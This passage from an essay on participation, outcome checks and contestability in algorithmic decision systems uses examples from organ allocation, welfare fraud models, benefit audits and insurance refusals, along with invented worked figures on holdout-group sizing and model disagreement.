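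The public hearings let people who would lose under LYFT object while it was still a draft, and showed that maximising life-years was a moral choice that statisticians couldn't settle. Analysts simulated each proposal using records of past patients and donors to show how many transplants each age group would gain or lose. Published data let people outside the committees check those forecasts and, after the new rules took effect in 2014, compare them with what happened.

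Even so, the process left in place a race-based measure of kidney function that had made many Black patients wait longer, which the transplant network corrected only years later. A carefully negotiated ranking also can't help patients if hospitals ignore it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that shortcuts in organ allocation steered donations to favoured hospitals, some of which kept private "hot lists" of preferred patients. Patients rarely learned whether they had been skipped.

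### The five-year limit in the UK liver score

The UK made a similar choice about livers. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) replaced a regional system with a national one that ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, the difference between how long a patient is likely to live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Few people would have predicted the result from these aims. The score sounds like LYFT, so one would expect it to favour the young.

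It does the opposite, because it counts only the first five years. These invented figures show how the limit can reverse a ranking:

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 35 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The real predictions follow the same pattern. In a model based largely on patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for people aged 60 or over and 861 days for people aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it was almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older group's median score was therefore nearly twice as high, 1,317 against 706, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

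Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how this changes what the score measures. About 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so the "with transplant" half of the calculation is much the same for everybody. The scheme's declared target is benefit, but in practice the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant. That is a reasonable target, and the US ranks liver patients by their likelihood of dying on the waiting list, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). The problem is that NHSBT told patients it was using a different target.

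In 2015, three years before launch, a patient group had warned that a five-year limit would underestimate how much younger patients could gain, and that the model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. The developers had chosen five years because longer records were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues found no explanation of why the warning had no effect, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the bias was.

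Allen, Taylor and colleagues' *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the developers simulated rankings by need, by survival after transplant and by benefit, then chose benefit by comparing deaths on the list and total life-years. They can point to a significant fall in deaths on the waiting list in the first two years. But the country moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, so the score may account for only part of the fall. The longer record is more mixed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6 to 12 per cent after the change, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before it.

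NHSBT has corrected other parts of the score. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, partly because the model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. NHSBT updated the estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit both times.

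In April 2025, seven patient organisations submitted a joint statement to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support published the statement as *NLOS Review* (2025). The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. The groups asked NHSBT to look again at the weight given to age, to count quality of life and to explain the formula. A target based entirely on survival leaves out suffering like that of one patient, who received a transplant at 27 and described secretly planning suicide after two years on the list.

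The review committee's draft that September accepted much of this. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025) lists the draft's recommendations, including a score based on need and quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. The charity also complained that NHSBT had left previously agreed changes undone for more than five years. By December the committee had finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, who had co-written papers criticising the score, and Lisa Mumford to lead the work of implementing the review.

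### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked the more basic question of whether to have the system at all. Smart Check was a model that flagged social assistance applications for closer investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past applications to recognise the kind that had needed further investigation. An employee then checked the model's label.

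At the end of 2021, the developers presented the model to the city's Participation Council, which advised on welfare and had up to 15 members, made up of citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought the city would process a disproportionate amount of personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications, without enough democratic control.

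The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination and went ahead with a pilot from April to August 2023. Removing them met part of the council's first objection but did not address the second, which no choice of variables could have resolved because it concerned the system's purpose.

Accounts of the pilot differ. According to the city's platform, Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but evaluators couldn't determine whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that examined versions of the model with two other news outlets, reported that the city had found the system "still not fair and effective". In November 2023 an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project, and the responsible alderman ended it because the city couldn't be sure it would prevent discrimination. The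 city council agreed in April 2024.

The platform credits citizen participation with a crucial role. Participation certainly changed the model, but its part in the decision to stop is less clear, because the alderman acted 20 months after the Participation Council's advice and in the same month as de Zwart's advice.

### What the designer has to decide

In all three cases, the people affected found a real problem with the target or the purpose. The outcome depended on when they were asked and who had to respond to them.

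| | US kidney formula | UK liver score | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates | Patient groups | Citizens and interest groups |
| Stage at which they objected | Draft formula | Proposed model, three years before launch | Built model, a year before the pilot |
| Their power | To comment and negotiate; others approved the rules | To comment | To advise |
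| First response | The designers limited the role of life-years | The five-year limit stayed | The developers removed variables |

**Whom to ask.** A designer should seek out people who would lose under the proposed ranking and people who never get onto the ranked list, as well as those asking for a better place on it. Some of them will be too ill or too wary of the institution to come to a meeting. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests involving civil society organisations and ombudsmen, who already act on behalf of affected people. An ombudsman who has read 500 complaints may also know more about how a rule fails than any one complainant. The designer should consult staff too. *Which Humans?* (2025) gives the example of child welfare, where leaving out caseworkers, foster families and young people in care can lead to decisions that endanger children.

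**When to ask.** *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand et al., 2025) has participants agree that a system is needed before they help design it, including its ranking criteria. Alfrink's framework also moves debate earlier, to the design stage. The UK liver review gathered patients' views early, but its final webinars in September 2025 gave patient charities an hour and the public an hour and a half to respond to recommendations the committee had already drafted.

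Ekstrand and colleagues judge participation by how far people can shape the final result, which is a better test than how many meetings they attend. A committee's rules can give them a modest amount of power. NHSBT has recruited patient partners for its organ advisory groups and changed the terms of reference so that a meeting is quorate only if they are present, although they can still lose every vote.

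For each objection, the institution should record who made it, what they predicted, who decided what to do and why, and what evidence would reopen the question. If the liver scheme's developers had recorded that they were using five years because they lacked longer data, and that they would compare scores by age once they had it, the 2022 update would have been an obvious time to make that comparison. The patient organisations asked the liver review to publish the results of its consultation, which would let people check whether the committee had dealt with what they told it.

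The people on any panel need to see the target and some of its results, as well as the list of inputs. Narayanan and colleagues note that official communications about the liver score emphasized its 28 variables, although the five-year limit mattered more to fairness than any of them. Ranking a few imaginary patients under each proposed target would have quickly shown the problem.

### Objections to participation

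People who join panels or sign petitions are seldom typical. The joint liver statement drew 103 signatures in a week, presumably from people in touch with the charities behind it. PSC Support represents patients with one disease and wants extra points for them, which would push other patients down the list. An institution that only counts objections will favour the best-organised groups. It can do better by investigating whether each objection is correct. The 2015 warning about the five-year limit would have been just as correct coming from one person, and the developers could have tested it with the data they already had.

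A more serious complaint is that institutions hold consultations to win acceptance for what they've already decided. Amsterdam's developers treated a recommendation to stop Smart Check as advice on how to continue. A binding veto for the Participation Council would have ended the project before it processed any real applications. But vetoes can also keep bad rules in place. If each side in the kidney debate had held one, the old system might have lasted even longer, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that the decade of discussion already left patients with a far worse system. A sensible compromise is to set a date for the decision and require someone with the authority to change the target to publish an answer to each serious objection before launch.

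A patient can see how a score treats people without knowing the statistics behind it, although some officials doubt that patients can understand a complicated formula. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old liver patient whose case the *Financial Times* investigated in 2023, asked the health service how the score worked and was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by a surgeon and saw how the score treated younger people.

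It is harder to show that participation leaves people better off. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which involving frontline users improved performance and uncovered risks that developers had missed, but finds most participatory projects limited in scope. The cases here support the finding about risks, and they also show participants changing a design, most clearly in the kidney case. None had a comparison group, so nobody knows what ranking the experts would have produced alone or how many patients would have lived under it. NHSBT has more than seven years of figures on deaths and transplants under the old liver score, so the new score could provide better evidence if NHSBT decides before launch which figures should improve and for whom.

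## Checking the system against outcomes it does not shape

Once an institution has decided which figures should improve, it needs someone to collect them, partly from people the system hasn't acted on. Many institutions wait for complaints instead, but a patient ranked 201st for a programme with 200 places doesn't know there is a decision to complain about. Even people who do object usually go no further if they are rejected. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that when insurers on the US health insurance marketplaces rejected a customer's appeal, only about 4 per cent of cases went to an outside reviewer.

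### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some errors would stay hidden even if everybody complained, because nobody knows what would have happened under the other decision. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The label is the outcome a model is supposed to predict, and the records contain it only for people who received a favorable decision earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, so a risk model can learn only from defendants whom judges released.

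Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 stroke patients for places in a rehabilitation unit. It admits the 600 whom the model expects to walk again, and 540 of them do. The other 400 go to nursing homes without the therapy, and few of them walk. The hospital wants to know how often it made the right decision, which depends on how many of the 400 would have walked after rehabilitation:

| Refused patients who would have walked | Right decisions | Share of all decisions |
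|---|---|---|
| None | 540 + 400 = 940 | 94% |
| 120 | 540 + 280 = 820 | 82% |
| 320 | 540 + 80 = 620 | 62% |
| All 400 | 540 + 0 = 540 | 54% |

The hospital's records are the same in every row.

Admitted patients who look similar on paper may be a poor guide to the missing outcomes. If doctors made the earlier decisions, they may have noticed things they didn't write down, such as how a patient coped with trying to stand. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer from such data only by assuming that, among people with the same record, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of being accepted. The second assumption fails at the hospital that refused ECMO to every transplant patient with severe lung failure. Without these assumptions, an evaluator may have to report a range, like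 the 54 to 94 per cent above.

Retraining a model on the people it accepted may not correct its errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone the model accepts succeeds, so the records contain no failures to learn from. In that case, the retrained model ends up as far from the best one as the range of possible models allows. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that fairness checks have the same weakness. An institution can compare acceptance rates between groups using complete records, but it can't tell from the outcomes of accepted people alone which group has more refused members who would have succeeded.

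The direct remedy is to accept some people whom the model would reject. If the stroke hospital gave places to 40 of the 400 refused patients, chosen by lottery, and 32 of them walked again, it could estimate that rehabilitation would work for about 80 per cent of the whole group, give or take 12 points. This would take 40 places from patients with higher scores, but that may be justified if it shows that the hospital is turning away hundreds of people who could walk again.

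A lottery cannot always be used. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they don't expect to recover, and then nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that models can score equally well on the patients whose outcomes are known, which leaves no statistical reason to prefer one for the rest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes testing models separately on the patients whose outcomes are uncertain, using experts' guesses about what would have happened. Using these guesses is better than silently dropping the patients from the test, but experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism will repeat those doctors' mistakes.

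### Four sources of outside evidence

For most systems, an institution can choose from several checks that are easier to defend than a lottery for life support.

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | What happens to similar people when nobody uses the score | Held-out people lose any benefit of the score |
| Randomised or staggered rollout | Whether people do better or worse where the system is in use | Some places get a useful system late |
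| Random audit | Decisions that break the institution's own rules, including ones nobody disputed | Investigators' time |
| Measurement by an outsider | Errors and outcomes that the operator has missed or left out | Extra staff and access to records |

### How a holdout group works

Naive retraining teaches a model about patients whose treatment the old score has already changed. Liley and colleagues proposed a holdout group as one remedy, and three of them helped to develop the idea in a later paper. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a cycle with three steps:

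1. Shortly before an update, the hospital picks some patients at random and calculates no score for them. Doctors treat them as they would if the score didn't exist.
2. Developers train the new model on these patients' records.
3. The hospital uses the new model for everyone else until the next update, when it picks another group.

The new model then estimates the risk a patient would face without a score, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to do something extra. The hospital can't get the same information from past patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them, and the score may have been one of those reasons.

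Doctors may also remember what kind of patient the score used to flag and treat unscored patients accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving the two groups separate staff where this is ethical. But a holdout alone doesn't solve the selective labels problem. If the doctors would refuse the same 400 stroke patients without the score, the hospital still won't learn how those patients respond to rehabilitation.

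### How many people to hold out

A bigger holdout group produces a better model but leaves more people without a score. Let *N* be the total number of people and *n* the number held out. The average cost per person is *k*₁ without a score and *k*₂(*n*) with a score trained on *n* people. Then:

total cost = *k*₁ · *n* + *k*₂(*n*) · (*N* − *n*)

The cost can be any harm that the hospital is able to count. Take an invented case in which it is emergency admissions, with *N* = 10,000, *k*₁ = 0.30 and *k*₂(*n*) = 0.20 + 4/*n*. Without a score, 30 in every 100 patients need an emergency admission. With a score trained on unlimited data, 20 would. Multiplying out the formula gives:

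total cost = 1,996 + 0.10*n* + 40,000/*n*

The middle term rises with *n* and the last one falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at *n*² = 400,000, so the best *n* is about 632. The table rounds the admissions to whole numbers.

| People held out | Admissions among them | Admissions among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 2,988 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 60 | 2,156 | 2,216 |
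| 632 | 190 | 1,933 | 2,122 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 1,616 | 2,216 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,004 | 2,504 |

A score trained on only 40 people does no good, since the total is the same as if nobody had a score. Holding out 432 people too few does as much harm as holding out 1,368 too many, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger group if in doubt.

In this example the best *n* grows with the square root of *N*. A health system with a million patients would need to hold out about 6,325 of them, or 0.6 per cent, while a small hospital with 1,000 patients would need to hold out 200, or 20 per cent. Small hospitals therefore have a strong reason to share a holdout group with others that use the same model and have similar patients.

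In a more realistic example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Assuming 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they found that the best size for the holdout group was 10,271 women. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, 8,172 and 8,164, so a hospital doesn't need to get the size exactly right. No hospital ran the holdout, and the calculation relies on published and synthetic data. It also appears to contain an error, because aspirin leaves a woman with about 63 per cent of her original risk, but the formula multiplies the risk by 0.37. The results illustrate the method, but hospitals shouldn't use them to set the size of a real group.

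### Is it fair to the people held out?

Held-out patients can object that the hospital has a useful score and chooses not to use it for them. In the invented case, being held out raises a patient's chance of an emergency admission from about 21 to 30 per cent, which means 59 extra admissions among 632 people.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives make scores less accurate for everyone. A hospital without a holdout group must keep using an ageing model or retrain it on patients whose care the model has influenced. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from these errors grows at least in proportion to the population. With well-chosen holdout groups and more frequent updates, it grows only as the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large would have roughly four times the harm. The paper assumes, among other things, that patients' true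 risks drift over time and that a more accurate score leads to better care.

According to the paper, some settings rule out a holdout. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, *k*₁ is effectively infinite, and the hospital has to accept a less accurate model. Holdouts are easier to justify for a condition like tooth decay, which isn't life-threatening and which dentists can often find without a score.

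The reply is weak while the old model still works well. In the invented case, the holdout brings the total to 2,122 admissions. If using the old model on everybody would lead to 2,050, the hospital should keep it for now and check again later. The total also doesn't show who bears the admissions. The held-out patients take the risk for a better model that mostly goes to other people. Holding a new lottery at each update at least keeps the same patients from bearing the risk every time.

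Both the objection and the reply need evidence that the score helps patients. The objection assumes that held-out people lose something, and the reply assumes that *k*₂(*n*) is below *k*₁. A high AUC supports neither assumption, so a hospital that bought its model for that reason should find out whether the score helps patients before debating whom to hold out.

### Rolling out in a random order

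The best time to check the system is when the institution introduces it. The institution can give the system to randomly chosen people or places (a randomised rollout) or to everyone eventually, in a random order (a staggered rollout).

A welfare ministry with 12 offices might introduce new software in three randomly chosen offices each quarter. In the second quarter, six offices would be using it and six wouldn't, so a seasonal rise in hiring would tend to affect both groups alike. If claimants in the first six offices log more applications but find no more jobs, the ministry can stop the rollout before the software reaches the other six. After a year, no offices without the software are left for comparison, whereas a holdout group can continue for as long as the system does.

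A rollout tests the whole arrangement, including staff who ignore the software and claimants who learn to satisfy it. It needs more people than it seems to, because claimants at the same office share a job market and staff. If each of the 12 offices has 200 claimants, and differences between offices account for just 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the 2,400 claimants provide about as much information for a simple comparison of offices as 480 unrelated people would.

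Randomised trials of ranking systems can mislead when people compete for the same places. Suppose a hospital with 200 nursing places uses a score for half its patients, chosen at random. The scored patients may do better only because they take places that unscored patients would otherwise have had. The trial would then show a benefit even if the score had only moved help from one group to the other. Randomising whole hospitals, each with its own places, avoids this error.

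### What random audits find

A random audit is a full review of decisions picked by chance, whether or not anyone objected to them. It is the easiest of the checks to defend because it doesn't require withholding anything from anyone.

The United States audits refusals of unemployment benefit this way. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from a workers' rights group, describes the programme, which is compulsory for states. Each year it samples at least 150 refusals per state of each of three types: those based on whether the worker had earned enough, on why the job ended, and on what the worker has done since, such as looking for another job. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews. Without interviews, an auditor at the welfare office with the faulty form would see too few applications on file and approve the cut.

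In 2023, 11.26 per cent of refusals for insufficient earnings were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to benefit on the law and the facts. The sample represented about 1.43 million refusals, so roughly 161,000 were improper. Many states must check a second period of earnings if a worker earned too little in the usual one. In the audit, refusals in which the state had recalculated the worker's earnings without applying another period made up 7 per cent of the total but more than a third of the improper ones. O'Rourke suggests that recalculated cases may be harder, but an agency with limited staff would still do well to check them first.

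Audits of payments can't replace audits of refusals. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* reports that in the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65 per cent of unemployment benefit, or $4.55 billion, and underpaid 0.50 per cent, or $179 million. These figures come from paid claims, so the underpayments don't include money owed to workers whom the state wrongly refused altogether.

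The same gap affects SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, announced a national payment error rate of 10.62 per cent for fiscal year 2025, above the 6 per cent threshold Congress set (USDA, 2026). States under pressure to lower that rate could refuse more doubtful applications, and the calculation would leave out the households they refused.

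A separate audit of refused and closed cases can catch this. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) lists errors in 139 of 811 such cases, or 17.14 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent. These errors include late decisions and unclear letters, so the rate isn't the share of households wrongly refused. About 22 per cent of the errors concerned the letters. A household that gets an unclear letter may have been rightly refused, but it will struggle to tell whether it was.

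Random audits have two main limits, and the first is precision. If a state's true error rate is 11 per cent, a sample of 150 refusals will typically give an estimate within about 5 percentage points of it. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to show whether a training course reduced it slightly. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, and the present minimum already requires 450 investigations per state each year.

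Audits are also limited because auditors compare decisions with the rules. They would approve every liver offer that correctly applied the five-year limit. Auditors can find cases where staff or software applied a rule wrongly, but the institution has to look at what happens to people afterwards to find out whether the rule itself harms them.

### Who does the measuring

An audit's results also depend on whom the auditors talk to and what they count. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a specialist team check a sample of benefit claims. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (DWP, 2026) estimates that DWP overpaid 3.2 per cent of spending in the latest financial year, or £9.9 billion, and underpaid 0.4 per cent, or £1.2 billion. These averages can hide problems in a single benefit. DWP underpaid 7 in 100 claims for Disability Living Allowance, up from 3 in 100 two years earlier,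 and every underpayment in the sample came from DWP's own wrong decisions about what people should get.

Before the 2022 figures, DWP checked State Pension payments using only information it already held. Reviewers now also contact pensioners, which has uncovered new types of error. Since 2024, DWP has also reported underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes in a separate publication, so the 0.4 per cent figure covers only official errors. Both changes are public, but someone who saw only a chart of the headline rate could easily mistake their effects for changes in how well the department was paying people.

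It is harder for an agency to grade its own work generously when a second organisation checks it. FOX 5 NY reports that states review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year and that USDA then re-examines roughly half of them. For unemployment benefit, a specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor shows that states sample and investigate their own refusals while federal offices monitor whether they follow the method, so the agency that refused a worker is also responsible for investigating whether the refusal was right.

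Even a fully independent auditor may lack the power to change anything. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the UK's public auditor qualified its opinion on DWP's 2024–25 accounts because of fraud and error, for the 37th year. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that it did so again the following year. Decades of public reporting have not reduced the errors enough to avoid a qualified opinion.

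Outsiders can measure both whether officials followed the rules and what happens to people. Tax records, for example, could show whether the welfare office's claimants had found work. But a more trustworthy record of what happened can't show what would have happened under a different decision. A national stroke register could accurately show that most of the 400 refused patients never walked again, but the hospital would still need to offer some of them rehabilitation to find out whether it had been wrong to refuse them.

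## Giving people the notice, reasons and data they need to find a mistake

A person affected by a decision can sometimes immediately spot a mistake that would take an auditor days to find. A claimant knows where she lived in March and which jobs she applied for by telephone. But she can use that knowledge only if the institution tells her that it has made a decision and shows her what it relied on. If it tells her only that her application "did not meet our criteria", she has nothing to check.

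### Contesting a decision or qualifying next time

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its file shows that she owes $30,000 on a car. The bank tells her that it would have approved her if she had owed $20,000 less. The bank is offering her *recourse*, meaning something a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. This is useful advice if she has the car loan. If she paid it off two years ago, the bank is advising her to repay money she doesn't owe, and she needs to contest the decision instead.

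Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two approaches by their assumptions. Recourse is based on the assumption that the bank is right and she would not repay the mortgage as things stand, so following the advice should change her finances as well as the bank's answer. A contest is based on the assumption that she would have repaid it, so the aim is to find evidence that will correct the bank's answer.

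Seeking recourse and contesting a decision also require different information. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse depends on things people can change, such as savings or work experience. People who suspect discrimination need to know about things they mostly can't change, such as race or age. The bank also has less reason to help an applicant contest a decision, since she may stop trusting it or bring a legal claim if she finds an error.

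### What counts as a wrong decision

Suppose a 70-year-old woman breaks her hip and needs her insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before she can spend four weeks in a rehabilitation unit. The insurer approves patients who are more likely than not to walk unaided afterwards. Its model estimates her chance at 42 per cent, so the insurer refuses her request.

Freiesleben and colleagues would distinguish three decisions here:

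- The *normatively correct* decision is the one the insurer would make if it knew the outcome. It would approve her if she would in fact walk again.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the facts used by the model really support. If *p*(*x*) is the true share of patients with facts *x* who walk again, and *τ* is the threshold (here 0.5), the insurer should approve when *p*(*x*) > *τ*.
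- The *actual* decision replaces the true share with the model's estimate, *p̂*, and the true facts with the recorded ones, *x̃*. The insurer approves when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

The first two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. If 42 of every 100 patients like her would walk again, the insurer follows its rule by refusing all 100, but the refusal is still wrong for 42 of them.

"Normative" refers only to the insurer's own aim. Someone who thinks the insurer should pay for rehabilitation even when it is unlikely to work is objecting to that aim, and evidence about one patient won't resolve the objection.

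The paper then sets out four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What the patient can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would walk again, so the refusal defeats the insurer's own aim | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The facts the model uses, if correctly recorded and weighed, support approval | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
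| Somewhere contestability | The insurer would make the wrong decision about some patient much like her | Counterfactuals or Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some patient much like her | LIME |

### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

The methods in the last two rows are common ways to explain a model without examining its internal workings. A *counterfactual* is a slightly different set of facts that would have changed the decision. *LIME* fits a simple linear model around one person's case to show which facts push the estimate up or down. An *Anchor* is a set of conditions that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases, whatever the other facts are.

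People judge these explanations by rules of thumb, such as expecting similar people to get the same answer or better mobility to help a patient's case. These rules have exceptions. For example, a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when a rule of thumb is right, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

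In one simple counterexample, every patient has a mobility score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of walking again. A faulty model doubles any score below 0.5. For scores of 0.5 or higher, it doubles the score and subtracts the result from 2.

| Score and true chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
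| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

A patient with a score of 0.20 is denied rehabilitation and receives a counterfactual explanation saying that she would have been approved with a score of 0.26. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't change the decision, and she is right. But the model's mistake is the approval at 0.26, so the fault she has found, though real, gives her no grounds for overturning her own denial.

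For a patient with a score of 0.60, LIME would show that better mobility lowers the estimate. That is absurd, yet the model decides correctly about everyone with a score near 0.60. For a patient with a score of 0.55, an Anchor would show that the model approves anyone with a score between 0.25 and 0.75. That conflicts with the sound rule that patients below 0.5 should be refused, but the model was right to approve this patient.

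Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such a conflict makes an error more likely, but they consider this a very weak starting point because most models are wrong somewhere.

### One refused claim and three kinds of evidence

Three other kinds of evidence could help the woman with the broken hip.

The insurer's file wrongly lists her as living in a nursing home before her fall. She had spent two weeks there while her daughter was away. Correcting the field to "own home" raises the model's estimate from 42 to 61 per cent, so the insurer's own rule requires approval. The argument depends on the model being right, which the insurer can hardly deny while it still uses the model.

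To make this argument, she has to see the data and find out whether correcting it would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose *what-if access*, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. If correcting the address had raised the estimate only to 47 per cent, the insurer should still fix its file, but she would need some other reason to overturn the refusal.

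**Equally good models can disagree.** Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, including the random numbers used to start training. Models trained with different choices can perform equally well overall and still disagree about one patient. Suppose the insurer trains 100 models, varying these choices each time, and 35 would approve her while 65 would refuse.

If approval is correct on the facts the models use, 65 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 35 are. Either way, the insurer's method of choosing a model had at least a 35 per cent chance of giving her the wrong answer. The general rule is:

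chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The rule holds if her data are correct and the insurer has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. Training too few models makes the problem look smaller. If the true split is 35 to 65 and the insurer trains only two models, they will disagree 45.5 per cent of the time, so the insurer's estimate of the bound will average about 23 per cent instead of 35. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the institution to draw the models at random without looking at the person's data, which would stop it from selecting models that agree.

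The insurer's letter should report how many models would approve or refuse her, rather than the bound, which ignores which side the insurer took. If 90 of the 100 models would have approved her, the bound falls to 10 per cent, even though her case is now much stronger because the insurer happened to use one of the few models that would refuse her. A split of 90 to 10 in her favour is a good argument for reversing the decision, whereas 35 to 65 is better treated as a reason for somebody to review her case properly.

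**Overlooked facts.** Five days after her operation, the woman walked ten steps with a frame. The model has no field for this. If 70 per cent of patients with her record who can do this go on to walk unaided, adding this fact would make the refusal incorrect, even though it was correct on the facts the model used.

The insurer probably doesn't have that 70 per cent figure, so she or her physiotherapist will have to persuade a person that the ten steps matter. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that institutions should be most willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the individual.

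They also offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it. The proof works for a decision threshold of 50 per cent but fails for others. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and 200 applicants who look identical each have an 85 per cent chance. The bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 30 of them. A new fact then divides them into 100 people with a 95 per cent chance and 100 with a 75 per cent chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and makes 5 bad loans to the first, so it is wrong about 80 people.

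The new fact still reduces the bank's total cost by the bank's own standards. Its 80 per cent threshold implies that a bad loan is four times as costly as a wrongful refusal, so the total falls from 120 to 95. The people it refuses may see this differently, which is a reason to let applicants decide whether to offer extra facts instead of making everyone supply them.

### When a counterfactual is enough

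Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that should trigger a review, and they ask only for the second. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal, so the two accounts are compatible even if a patient has enough evidence for a review under one but not enough for a reversal under the other.

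The papers also consider different complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, where Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he can object that the employer had no right to use his race, without having to show that the model was inaccurate.

Often he would need more than that. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. The rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview, but not that his condition caused the low score or was irrelevant to the work. His reports from earlier jobs did help to show that it was irrelevant.

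The employer can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. It might truthfully tell an applicant that a PhD would have got her the job, without mentioning that being a white man would have too. Changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference, so she would have to test the two together. With *k* characteristics to check, there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations, or 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. There would have to be a limit on the number of queries to protect other people's privacy.

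The two papers largely agree about data errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose file overstates her debts. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention debt. Showing her the file and asking whether it was correct would be simpler for the bank.

### How often people find mistakes in their own records

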